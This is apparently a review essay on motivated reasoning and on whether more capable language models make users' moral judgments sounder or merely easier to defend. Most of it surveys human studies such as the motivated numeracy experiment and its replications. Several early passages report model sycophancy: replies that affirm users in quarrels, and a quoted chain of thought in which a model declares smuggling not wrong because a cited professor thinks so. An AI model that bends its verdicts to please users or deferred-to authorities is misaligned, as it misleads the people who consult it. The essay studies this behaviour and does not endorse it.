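# Does Greater Reasoning Capability Make AI-Assisted Moral Judgment Better or More Motivated?

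## What does it mean for moral judgment to be better, or more motivated?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. Psychologists have long studied it in people, and some suspect that clever people are no less prone to it than others and may even be better at it. The same concern arises with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models reason more capably every year, and people ask them moral questions. AI-assisted moral judgment is the judgment of right and wrong that a person forms after consulting such a model. Greater capability might make that judgment sounder, or only easier to defend.

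Suppose a woman comes home from a long shift, finds her partner's friends in the living room and curtly asks them to leave. Her partner is furious. That night she tells a chatbot the story and asks whether she was in the wrong. Such requests are common. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), people sought personal guidance in about 6% of sampled conversations with its model Claude, and 12% of these guidance conversations were about relationships. Part of the appeal is that a machine seems impartial. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) quotes a user who said in 2023 that the bot's responses rested on "analysis and data, not human emotions".

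*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes sample answers from OpenAI's GPT 5.1 that differ in how far they side with the woman. One begins "You're not wrong at all", while another grants that she was not objectively wrong "but you did miss a social cue". A stronger model could write a better version of either answer. It might notice her passing mention that her partner had told her about the visit two days earlier, and help her see that she owed his guests some courtesy. Or it might use the same story to defend her without saying anything false, by pointing out that she needed rest, that the home is hers too, and that her partner had announced the visit instead of asking.

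### Directional goals and rationalization

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) counts as a motive "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a conclusion she has fixed in advance. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a voter who may endorse a policy because her party proposed it, or may weigh the arguments for and against it. A conclusion is congenial if it suits the reasoner's group, interests or self-image. For the woman in the quarrel, "I was right" is congenial and "I was rude to his friends" is not.

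*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats wanting the truth and wanting a particular answer as separate goals, so a person may hold both strongly. Some researchers instead see each goal as the reverse of the other. Wanting to be accurate also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kunda pointed out that trying harder helps only people who have a better method available and recognize it as better. Someone who trusts a faulty method may apply it more diligently.

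Kunda also argued that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. A student who wants to expect academic success will search her memory for past successes and may form a theory of why her personality suits her to study. She does not notice that her search is one-sided, so she keeps what Kunda, following earlier researchers, called an "illusion of objectivity". If a shortage of respectable arguments is what limits wishful belief, then greater reasoning skill weakens that limit by making such arguments easier to find. But skill also makes it easier to see that an argument fails, and Kunda's account does not settle which effect is larger.

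Rationalization means producing reasons for a verdict that those reasons did not bring about. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, illustrate it with Dana, who gets a $20 bill in change from a newspaper seller who meant to hand her $1. She keeps it, thinking that the man is a fool, that his papers were wet last week, and that everybody does the same. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had watched a stranger do it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two counterfactual tests. Dana was probably rationalizing if she would have stayed about as confident without those reasons available to her, and if she would have found them insufficient had she not wanted the money. The tests are only diagnostic, because even a determined rationalizer sometimes runs out of plausible reasons or happens on a good one.

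Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion can be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a reader who hunts for flaws in an ice cream lobby's study showing that ice cream prolongs life. She has good grounds for suspicion before she starts. Their narrower definition of rationalization also requires a distorting factor, such as self-interest, that has little bearing on whether the conclusion is true.

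### Reasoning ability in people and in models

Some of the strongest directional goals come from groups. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group they value. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) explains why this reasoning can benefit a person. One citizen's mistake about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she can lose her friends' trust if she holds a belief they associate with the other side. Moral judgments can come under the same pressure. A member of a close congregation who concludes that its minister behaved badly may lose the other members' trust, whether or not the conclusion is correct.

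Research on whether ability helps has relied heavily on two measures. Numeracy, which researchers measure with a short test, is the ability and disposition to use quantitative information. A numerate reader sees at once that 10 recoveries among 20 patients are a better record than 30 among 100. Cognitive reflection is the disposition to check the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known test item, which Kahan reproduces, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The item relies on the distinction between fast, associative thinking, often called System 1, and slow, effortful deliberation, or System 2.

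*Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* argues that deliberation has several functions, including justifying a response as well as generating one, so it does not always correct the biases of fast thinking. A woman who lies awake after a quarrel is deliberating both when she works out what she owed her guests and when she prepares her case for the morning. Motivated numeracy is the claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill mainly when it yields an answer they like, and so polarize more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with figures on gun control in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*.

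Something similar could happen in a language model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The chain of thought might contain the carried digits for a sum, or a list of what each person in a quarrel knew and did. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and *Lie to Me* (2026) defines reasoning models by that method.

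A chain of thought can also contain a defence of a verdict taken from someone else. *MONICA* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked about a person who smuggles narcotics into a prison and sells them there. The question comes with a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C, on which the smuggling is not clearly wrong. The model writes, "But the professor thinks C, so Scenario 1 is not wrong", and elsewhere gives the rationale that illegal acts are not necessarily immoral if nobody intends harm.

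This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts or merits support. Researchers still dispute the term's boundaries, as Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. Much of the earlier work looked for agreement with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that this leaves out much personal advice. They use "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Such a reply can even contradict the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the model answers that they did what was right for them. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also drops the requirement of factual error. It counts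 a reply as sycophantic when it affirms the user at the expense of independent judgment or appropriate correction, so the term can be used for moral questions.

A reply can be kind without being sycophantic. Isley and colleagues imagine a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad. The model can acknowledge the poem's appeal and still name its flaws. They call it substantive sycophancy when the user's liking changes the verdict. By that standard, a gentle message telling the woman that she was rude is independent, while a brusque one that clears her only because she hoped for it is sycophantic.

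### Whose capability is in question

Whether reasoning capability improves moral judgment can be a question about the person, the model, or the two working together. For the person, the question is whether reflective or numerate people judge their own conduct more fairly. For the model, it is whether a stronger model, or the same model with a longer chain of thought, gives sounder verdicts that depend less on who is asking. For the two together, it is whether the person judges a situation better after talking with the model than they would have alone.

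The answers may differ. The model might write an excellent reply that she ignores. A model with no bias toward its users could still help her rationalize if she asks it for the strongest case on her side. Ellis (2018), in a blog post with Schwitzgebel, remarks that rationalization, like crime, requires "a motive and an opportunity". In a conversation with a chatbot, the person can bring the motive and the model can provide the opportunity. Her own skill also matters, since an articulate user can more easily tell the story so that she seems blameless, perhaps by leaving out the two days' notice. Studies therefore need to measure the model's reply and the user's belief afterwards separately, as Cheng and colleagues do.

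It is harder to say whether a model can have a wish at all. Even for people, Kunda set aside how the mind represents motives. An observer can make progress without settling whether models have wishes, by checking whether their verdicts change depending on which conclusion is welcome.

### Average quality and the congeniality gap

We therefore need to distinguish two quantities. Average quality is how good a reasoner's judgments are across all cases. The congeniality gap is the difference in accuracy or approval between cases where the correct or better-supported answer is congenial and cases where it is not. If correct answers exist and the two kinds of case are equally common, average quality is the mean of the two accuracy rates, and the gap is the congenial rate minus the uncongenial rate. Some invented figures show how the two quantities can diverge.

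| Reasoner | Accuracy, congenial answer correct | Accuracy, uncongenial answer correct | Average quality | Congeniality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| More accurate, equally even-handed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| No more accurate, more one-sided | 75% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |
| More accurate and more one-sided | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |

The reasoner in the last row is right more often than at the starting point, even when the truth is unwelcome, but the gap has grown from zero to 30 points. This case causes arguments because a researcher who looked only at accuracy would correctly report that reasoning helps, while one who looked only at the gap would correctly report that it biases judgment.

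This independence is limited because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A reasoner who averages 95% over equal numbers of both sorts of case can have a gap of at most 10 points. As accuracy nears 100%, a shrinking gap may therefore reflect only fewer errors, rather than a more even split of errors between the two sorts of case.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) is a close precedent from research on misinformation. It uses signal detection theory to separate truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, from myside bias, a lower bar for claims that fit one's views. Someone with strong myside bias tends to accept welcome claims and reject unwelcome ones whether or not they are true, and so tends to be right only when the correct answer suits them. The congeniality gap measures this pattern. The paper also measures a general acceptance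 threshold, which is how readily a person accepts claims overall. Someone who believed every claim would have low accuracy but no congeniality gap, at least on a balanced set of claims.

A gap does not by itself prove a motive. People often already believe what they want to be true, so wishes and prior beliefs predict much the same errors. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. If the woman has been considerate to guests for years, she has some evidence that she is a considerate host, and her doubts about the accusation may come from that record rather than vanity. A model might likewise have learned from its training to expect certain people to be at fault in such quarrels, apart from any tendency to please.

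### Scoring without an answer key

The bat-and-ball problem has a correct answer, but a quarrel over houseguests usually has none that everyone accepts. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that this is part of why people rationalize so readily about moral questions. People care intensely about these questions, outside correction is rarely straightforward, and judgments depend heavily on how plausible a consideration feels. In Kunda's terms, more arguments will pass as respectable, so the check on wishful belief is weaker.

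Researchers have to use stand-ins for good moral judgment. Cheng and colleagues use r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on whether they were at fault. They warn that the human responses in their comparisons probably reflect prevailing American norms, and they do not present these responses as an ideal for models. The voters also usually have only the poster's account, just as a chatbot usually has only the user's, and a verdict that is fair based on that account may be unfair to the other person. Anthropic lists what good guidance from AI means, and how to measure it, among its open questions.

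Measuring the congeniality gap depends less on knowing the correct answers. Suppose the partner gives the same model the same facts from his side. If the model tells her that she alone was right and tells him that he alone was right, at least one verdict is mistaken, even if we don't know which. This comparison can't measure average quality, because a model that always sided with the older partner would give consistent verdicts and still judge quarrels poorly.

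## How could better reasoning produce more biased conclusions?

An arithmetic problem has an answer key, so researchers can use it to measure both average quality and the congeniality gap. The best-known study to do this is the motivated numeracy experiment, which Kahan and colleagues posted as a working paper in September 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. Its numerate participants read political data more accurately than the others when the correct answer suited their politics, but their skill made little difference when it didn't.

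### Two explanations for disputes about facts

Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations for why Americans still disagree about climate change, nuclear waste and gun laws even though good evidence is widely available. According to the science comprehension thesis, they disagree because most people know little science and rely on fast, associative thinking, which leads them to focus on vivid dangers and on evidence they already like. If so, people who can handle data and who check their first impressions should make fewer of these mistakes.

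According to the identity-protective cognition thesis, group conflict leads people to biased conclusions. They can understand the evidence well enough, but some factual claims have come to signal which group a person belongs to. Suppose a man owns a hardware store in a town where nearly everyone opposes gun control. If he came to believe that bans on concealed handguns reduce crime, his belief would not change any law, but he might lose friends and some customers. The incentive is the same with beliefs about climate change.

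A shopkeeper in a town that favours gun control has the same reason to believe the opposite. If everyone reasons this way, the country may never agree on which laws work, and no single person can prevent that by changing his own mind. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons". The argument also assumes that the shopkeeper finds it hard to keep a belief private or to voice one he does not hold, since he can lose customers only over what he says.

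A clever shopkeeper is under the same pressure as any other to agree with his town, and he can find support for its view that his neighbours would miss. The two theses therefore differ on what happens as reasoning improves. If poor understanding causes the disagreement, the most capable people on each side should be closest together, but if group loyalty causes it, they may be furthest apart. Most facts do not divide people by group. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on such matters more capable people should be right more often.

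### The skin cream and the gun ban

In spring 2013, the polling firm YouGov gave each of 1,111 American adults one of four versions of the same problem. In one version, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes and counted how many patients got better or worse over two weeks. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, reuse the figures and explain the calculation. The participants saw only the four counts, and the last column here adds the calculation they needed.

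| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298, or 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128, or 83.6% |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. Most people take one of two shortcuts with such a table. Some compare the 223 cream users who improved with the 75 who got worse, ignoring the patients who went without. Others compare the 223 with the 107 who improved without the cream, ignoring that more than twice as many patients used it. Both shortcuts suggest that the cream works, but a larger share of patients improved without it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would fail. As Yu and Opfer point out, someone who uses either one does worse than someone who ignores the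 numbers and guesses.

Another version kept the four numbers but swapped the column headings, so 223 became the number of cream users whose rash got worse, and the correct answer became that the cream helped. The other two versions used the same numbers, but the rows stood for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns for cities where crime fell or rose. All four versions therefore required the same arithmetic. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to versions, they could see how much accuracy depended on what the answer would mean to the person reading it.

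The average participant solved 3.7 of the nine word problems on the numeracy scale. Three of the nine came from the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, so the scale measures the habit of checking first answers as well as skill with numbers. The researchers combined party and ideology into one political score. They assumed that liberal Democrats would welcome the result that a ban reduces crime and that conservative Republicans would welcome the opposite result.

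### Where numeracy helped

Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong, which is worse than chance. Even in the top half of the numeracy scale, only 48% read the skin-cream data correctly. Performance became good only around the 90th percentile, among people who had solved at least seven of the nine problems. In this group, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban.

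Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare typical partisans who had solved seven numeracy problems with those who had solved three. The more numerate liberal Democrat was 32 percentage points more likely than the less numerate one to read the data correctly when they showed that the ban reduced crime, but only 11 points more likely when they showed that it increased crime. For conservative Republicans, the advantage was 21 points when the data showed an increase in crime and 3 points when they showed a reduction.

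The congeniality gap on guns was therefore 25 percentage points among less numerate partisans and 45 among more numerate ones. (Kahan and colleagues write "45% more likely" in the published version, but the working paper makes clear that they mean percentage points.) The difference of 20 points has a margin of error of 16, so numeracy might have widened the gap by as little as 4 points or as much as 36. The small advantages of 3 and 11 points have margins of 16 and 20, so they are compatible with both no benefit and a sizeable one.

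A simple average of the four estimated advantages is about 17 points, so the more numerate partisans were more accurate about guns overall as well as more one-sided, though the published discussion does not dwell on this. The experiment therefore does not show that numeracy makes people worse at judging political evidence.

When their party's answer was correct, numerate partisans did better than less numerate ones, so they cannot all have simply picked that answer without looking at the numbers. Democrats and Republicans did not differ in arithmetic either, since they performed alike on the skin cream problem. Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people "settle" for a shortcut when it gives an answer they like, but look harder when they dislike the answer, and have the skill to find the mistake.

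This reading is plausible, but the experiment recorded answers rather than effort, so nobody observed participants settling. Each participant also saw only one table, so the gap describes groups rather than any individual's bias. One result that the researchers had not expected points to something besides party loyalty. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to be right when the data showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all outlooks already expected gun bans to fail. Later replications have had mixed results, and in Yu and Opfer's, the pattern followed people's prior beliefs rather than their politics.

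### A model of selective checking

A toy model shows how skill could widen the gap without any change in motive. It is only an illustration, and Kahan and colleagues did not fit it to their data. Suppose the quick answer is always wrong, as in the table above. A person checks it with probability *u* if it is unwelcome and *c* if it is welcome. A check succeeds with probability *a*, which stands for ability. If she does not check, or the check fails, she keeps the quick answer.

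There are only two possible answers, so the quick answer is unwelcome when the truth is welcome. In that case she checks with probability *u* and is right with probability *ua*. When the truth is unwelcome, the quick answer is welcome, so she checks with probability *c* and is right with probability *ca*. Her congeniality gap is the difference, *a*(*u* − *c*). If the two cases are equally common, her average accuracy is *a*(*u* + *c*)/2.

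If *u* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, she checks unwelcome answers three times as often as welcome ones. With an ability of 0.3, she is right 27% of the time when the truth is welcome and 9% of the time when it is not, a gap of 18 points and an average of 18%. If her ability rises to 0.9, the gap grows to 54 points and the average to 54%. (The gap and the average match only because *u* is three times *c*.) She is no more partisan than before, but the gap grows because each check is now more likely to give her the right answer.

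A wish might instead have a constant effect, putting accuracy *b*/2 above its average when the truth is welcome and *b*/2 below it when the truth is unwelcome. Greater ability would then raise accuracy equally in both cases and leave the gap at *b*. A more able person might also check welcome answers more often.

| Invented reasoner | Accuracy, truth welcome | Accuracy, truth unwelcome | Average | Gap |
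|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 27% | 9% | 18% | 18 points |
| High ability, selective checking | 81% | 27% | 54% | 54 points |
| High ability, constant bias | 63% | 45% | 54% | 18 points |
| High ability, checks everything equally | 81% | 81% | 81% | 0 points |

The last row shows the result we would hope for if the science comprehension thesis is right. If numerate people have a stronger habit of checking as well as more skill, *c* should rise along with *a*. With these figures, *c* would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.7 to keep the gap at 18 points, and a larger rise would narrow it. The dispute between the two theses is therefore largely about whether people who reason well also question answers they like.

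The model leaves out that quick answers are often right in ordinary life, so a person who seldom questions them may do well. It also assumes that checking an answer can only correct an error, when in practice it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. For example, the woman who asked her partner's friends to leave may have felt at once that she had been rude, and checking that unwelcome thought could lead her to a good excuse or a bad one.

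### Reasoning as a way of persuading others

Group loyalty cannot be the whole explanation, because people also defend opinions that no group cares about. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose a more general account, the argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. Someone trying to persuade has little use for arguments against her own side. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments but fairer when they evaluate someone else's, provided they want to be well informed.

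Part of the evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, which show 4, E, 7 and K. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side, and the task is to say which cards one must turn over to test it. Many people choose E and 4, but the correct choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind the 4 could. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but groups reached 80% in some experiments. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after somebody thoroughly convinced them.

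A variant of the puzzle comes close to measuring the difference between *u* and *c*. The experimenters replaced the rule about vowels with a stereotype about all the members of some group. More than half of the participants who belonged to the group and found the stereotype insulting chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition. The insulted participants were presumably no better at logic than the rest, but they had a reason to want the stereotype refuted and looked for the card that could prove it false.

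Mercier and Sperber's evidence is less clear on whether ability makes the bias worse. They cite work by the political scientists Taber and Lodge in which people who knew the most about politics became the most polarized, apparently because they could think of more counterarguments. But they also report that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affects nearly everyone regardless of general intelligence. This fits the constant bias in the table better than a gap that grows with skill. The argumentative theory explains why intelligent people remain biased, but it implies that they are more biased than others only where their knowledge gives them more to argue with.

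One experiment they describe tests moral judgment directly. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2008) had participants divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task was short and fun, the other long and hard, and participants could choose who did which or let a computer assign them at random. People who gave themselves the easy task rated this as fairer than people who were left with the hard one did. The difference disappeared when participants judged while distracted. This suggests that people who took the easy task felt it was unfair and then reasoned their way out of that feeling. The experiment needed no answer key because it compared judgments of the same act from two positions. Still, it is a single experiment, and distraction may affect more than a person's ability to make excuses.

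On this account, people can correct one another better than they correct themselves. In a study of general knowledge, participants answered questions such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Asking them for reasons in favour of their answer did not change their confidence, as if they had already thought of such reasons. Asking for reasons against it made them less overconfident. Discussion can also reduce overconfidence if the members of a group disagree and want to know the truth. If they all agree from the start, they give one another new arguments that nobody tests, and become more certain of their shared opinion.

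### When a longer chain of thought adds bias

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, describe human thinking as if a language model produced it. They propose that people decide what to do by completing patterns, in effect asking how someone like them usually behaves in similar circumstances. Some of the norms that guide them are explicit, like the rule to compare ratios rather than raw counts. Others are implicit habits that people follow without being able to state them, including habits that belong to a political identity.

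In this theory, a quick judgment is a short chain of thought and deliberation is a longer one. On the bat-and-ball problem, a short chain ends at the tempting wrong answer, which a longer chain corrects by setting up two equations. But if an implicit norm steers the chain, each new step can add another reason for the conclusion that fits the norm, so the reasoning may become more biased as it gets longer.

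Leibo and colleagues imagine a participant in the gun-ban experiment who believes in gun control. He notices that crime fell in most of the cities with a ban. To check, he works out the ratios and finds that cities without a ban did better. He decides that he must have misunderstood the numbers. Then he reasons that the cities without a ban were probably different to begin with, so comparing ratios is not valid. He returns to the raw counts and concludes that the ban worked.

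His objection is reasonable, since cities that pass gun bans may well differ from cities that do not. But it gives him no reason to trust the raw counts, and he would probably not have thought of it if the ratios had supported his view. A less numerate person might not have thought of it at all, which is why Leibo and colleagues suggest that expertise can make this kind of rationalization easier.

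The imagined participant carries on past the first welcome answer, where a person who settles would stop, and then finds the truth and explains it away. To represent this in the toy model, suppose that an able person checks every answer with probability 0.9 and succeeds with probability 0.9, but accepts an unwelcome result only a third of the time. He is right in 81% of cases when the truth is welcome and 27% when it is not. These are the same rates as the able selective checker's, so the answers alone could not show which of the two he was.

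The two accounts predict different effects of greater ability. Under selective checking, more ability can never make a person less accurate about unwelcome truths, but it can if ability also makes people better at explaining things away. In the gun-ban experiment, the estimated effect of numeracy on accuracy about unwelcome truths was slightly positive, which gives no sign of a decline, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one. Leibo and colleagues present a theory and an invented train of thought, with no new data on what participants were thinking. Their theory also allows longer reasoning to either correct an error or entrench it, so it is hard to refute unless we can predict which norm will govern the reasoning.

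The difference matters when trying to improve judgment through more thought, whether in a person or in a reasoning model. If the bias comes from stopping too soon, a longer chain of thought should uncover more unwelcome truths and reduce the bias, but if the reasoner can explain away what it finds, the extra steps give it more opportunity to do so.

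## Has the finding about numerate people held up?

The gun-ban experiment's most famous finding has mostly failed to replicate. People tend to read political data more accurately when the answer suits their side, but in most later studies this advantage is no larger among numerate people than among others. The best single test comes from Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They registered their plan before collecting data from 2,355 American adults in AmeriSpeak, a panel that uses random sampling to represent the US population.

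Each participant read about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. A table compared cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not, using the same four numbers as Kahan and colleagues. The conclusion that the numbers supported was assigned at random. Participants had already stated their position on the topic and taken a nine-item numeracy test.

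Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was congenial. The same rise in numeracy added about 11 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer whether that answer was congenial (regression coefficient 0.111) or not (0.110). Motivated numeracy predicts that numeracy will help clearly more when the answer is congenial, but Stagnaro and colleagues estimated the extra benefit at 0.002.

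On gun control, the congeniality gap was 19 points among participants below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, whereas Kahan and colleagues had found the larger gap among the more numerate. This reversal may be due to chance, since only about 470 people saw each topic and the result was not statistically significant. The taxation result came closest to the original pattern, but it was not significant either.

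These results fit the toy model's constant bias better than selective checking. If people checked selectively, numeracy should help most when the truth is welcome. Selective checking could still be happening if numerate people also question welcome answers more often, by just enough to offset their greater skill, but that would be something of a coincidence.

### The dispute over samples

Stagnaro and colleagues report that one independent team, in Australia, had already replicated the original finding, while six studies had failed to and three had found mixed results. However, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists four successful replications, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 participants.

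Part of the disagreement may arise because researchers use "motivated numeracy" in different ways. Some use it for the finding that people read data more accurately when it supports their views, and others only for the finding that this gap is larger among numerate people. Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced the effect, but they found no sign that numeracy enlarged the gap. Their 746 participants, most of them British, read either about the skin cream or about a stricter border policy meant to reduce radicalization among immigrants. Egalitarian participants did worse when the table showed that the stricter policy worked, while those who favoured hierarchy did better.

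On its own, this is weak evidence against Kahan and colleagues. The team planned for 1,600 participants but could not afford that many, and their simulations showed that the smaller sample they used could have missed a small effect. Everyone also spent about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, and without a comparison group that skipped this step, we can't tell whether it changed how numerate people reasoned.

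Kahan and Peters had replied to the early failures in a 2017 paper whose title called rumours of nonreplication "greatly exaggerated". They argued that a fair test needs a large sample that reflects typical Americans, and that small convenience samples might explain the failures. The objection is reasonable because a group of students or online workers may include few of the ordinary partisans who are supposed to show the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore consulted one of the original authors, who confirmed that AmeriSpeak was representative enough to meet the objection. Their sample was also twice the size of the original. The objection therefore does little to explain their failure to replicate the finding, though it may still explain some of the others.

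### When the table is easier to read

A table that makes the correct answer obvious should help biased readers if they stop thinking too soon, but it should do little if they explain unwelcome answers away.

*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two British experiments, with 974 and 1,004 participants. Some participants saw invented data on whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that covers attitudes to authority, tradition and social order. The researchers expected high scorers to welcome the finding that support had risen.

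Everyone attempted the problem twice. In the first experiment, the second attempt came with a written explanation of the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages in the table.

| Authoritarianism | Correct answer | Accuracy with counts only | Accuracy with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Congenial | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| High | Uncongenial | 31.1% | 62.2% |
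| Low | Congenial | 65.8% | 86.8% |
| Low | Uncongenial | 46.9% | 73.5% |

Among the high scorers, the gap fell from 33 points to 2 because their accuracy doubled when the correct answer was unwelcome. Among the low scorers, it fell only from 19 points to 13, and even the 19-point gap was not statistically significant. The change among the high scorers suggests that most of them had stopped before working out the ratios. If they had already worked out the ratios and rejected them, seeing them in print should not have changed their answers.

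The evidence is limited because this comparison included 171 people and had no control group that tried the problem a second time without help. People can also read a table correctly and still not believe it. Gustafsson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which easier numbers raised accuracy but left most of the bias, perhaps because participants still had to realise they should compare proportions.

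Numeracy did not enlarge the gap in either experiment, but political content reduced numerate people's advantage. In the second experiment, over both attempts, they answered 85% of skin-cream problems correctly and 75% of prayer-room problems. Less numerate participants did about equally badly on both. Numerate people may put less effort into a problem when they already have an opinion about it, whether or not the correct answer supports that opinion.

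### A wish or a prior belief

Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no congeniality gap. They surveyed Americans in the last week of October 2020, just before the presidential election, and expected a clear partisan split. Participants read tables of data about masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had endorsed as a treatment. The 1,114 Democrats and Republicans in the analysis read the data about equally well whichever party the answer favoured, and numeracy did not change this. More numerate people were not more accurate either, which is odd in a test of arithmetic and suggests that many participants never did the calculation.

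(The same authors cite a preregistered replication, evidently one that Persson led in 2021, as a failure to find motivated numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed.)

People's prior beliefs had a large effect, even on a question in which neither party had an obvious stake. One table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When the numbers showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, as most people believed, 84% read them correctly. When the same numbers showed the reverse, 91% got the answer wrong.

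This points to a general difficulty in studying motivated reasoning. A careful person should be slower to accept a surprising result than an expected one, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. Suppose two in three studies of gun laws reach the right conclusion, and Ana is 90% sure that a handgun ban reduces crime while Ben is 10% sure. Both read a study concluding that the ban increases crime.

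Ana and Ben should update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For Ana, the chance that the ban works and the study is wrong was 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.30. The chance that the ban backfires and the study is right was 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.067. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives about 82%, which is how sure she should now be that the ban works. The same calculation lowers Ben's probability that the ban works from 10% to about 5%.

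Ana now thinks the study is probably wrong, and Ben thinks it is almost certainly right. An observer might accuse them both of motivated reasoning, although neither wants a particular answer and both have moved in the direction of the evidence. People who reason well may apply their prior beliefs more consistently. If so, the best reasoners would disagree most about a study's quality, even if none of them were protecting an identity.

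Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, raise this objection to earlier work, including an experiment in Kahan's 2013 paper. Kahan described the cognitive reflection test to participants as a measure of open-mindedness. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics do. Participants on the left and right each rated the test as more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this gap was largest among the most reflective participants. But someone who already thinks the other side is closed-minded has a reason to doubt a test that scores that side as more open-minded, apart from wanting their own side to look good.

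How people rate evidence can also be a poor guide to what they come to believe. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. These women criticised the research more than other readers did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

The objection has less force against the experiments with tables, because participants had to report what the numbers showed, not whether a policy works in the real world. Gustafsson and colleagues therefore call a biased answer irrational whatever caused it, and suggest that motives probably helped to shape the prior beliefs anyway. It can still be reasonable to consider a prior belief when deciding whether to check an answer. Someone who calculates an answer she finds very unlikely has some reason to suspect a mistake, and no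 similar reason when the answer is the one she expected.

When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs, the advantage of a politically congenial answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. A match with a participant's prior belief added a further 6 points. This suggests that group loyalty has some effect of its own. However, surveys measure beliefs only roughly, and the part they miss may be counted as an effect of party. Kahan, quoted by Maguire and colleagues, raises the opposite objection, that group loyalty can produce both the prior belief and the biased reading. If so, controlling for the belief removes part of the bias that researchers want to measure.

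### A Bayesian benchmark

Tappin and colleagues recruited about 500 Americans online and worked out what an unbiased person with each participant's prior beliefs would conclude. Participants judged how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. One statement was that the average American worker's wages had risen during Barack Obama's last four years in office. Eight statements favoured Democrats and eight favoured Republicans, and half of each set were true.

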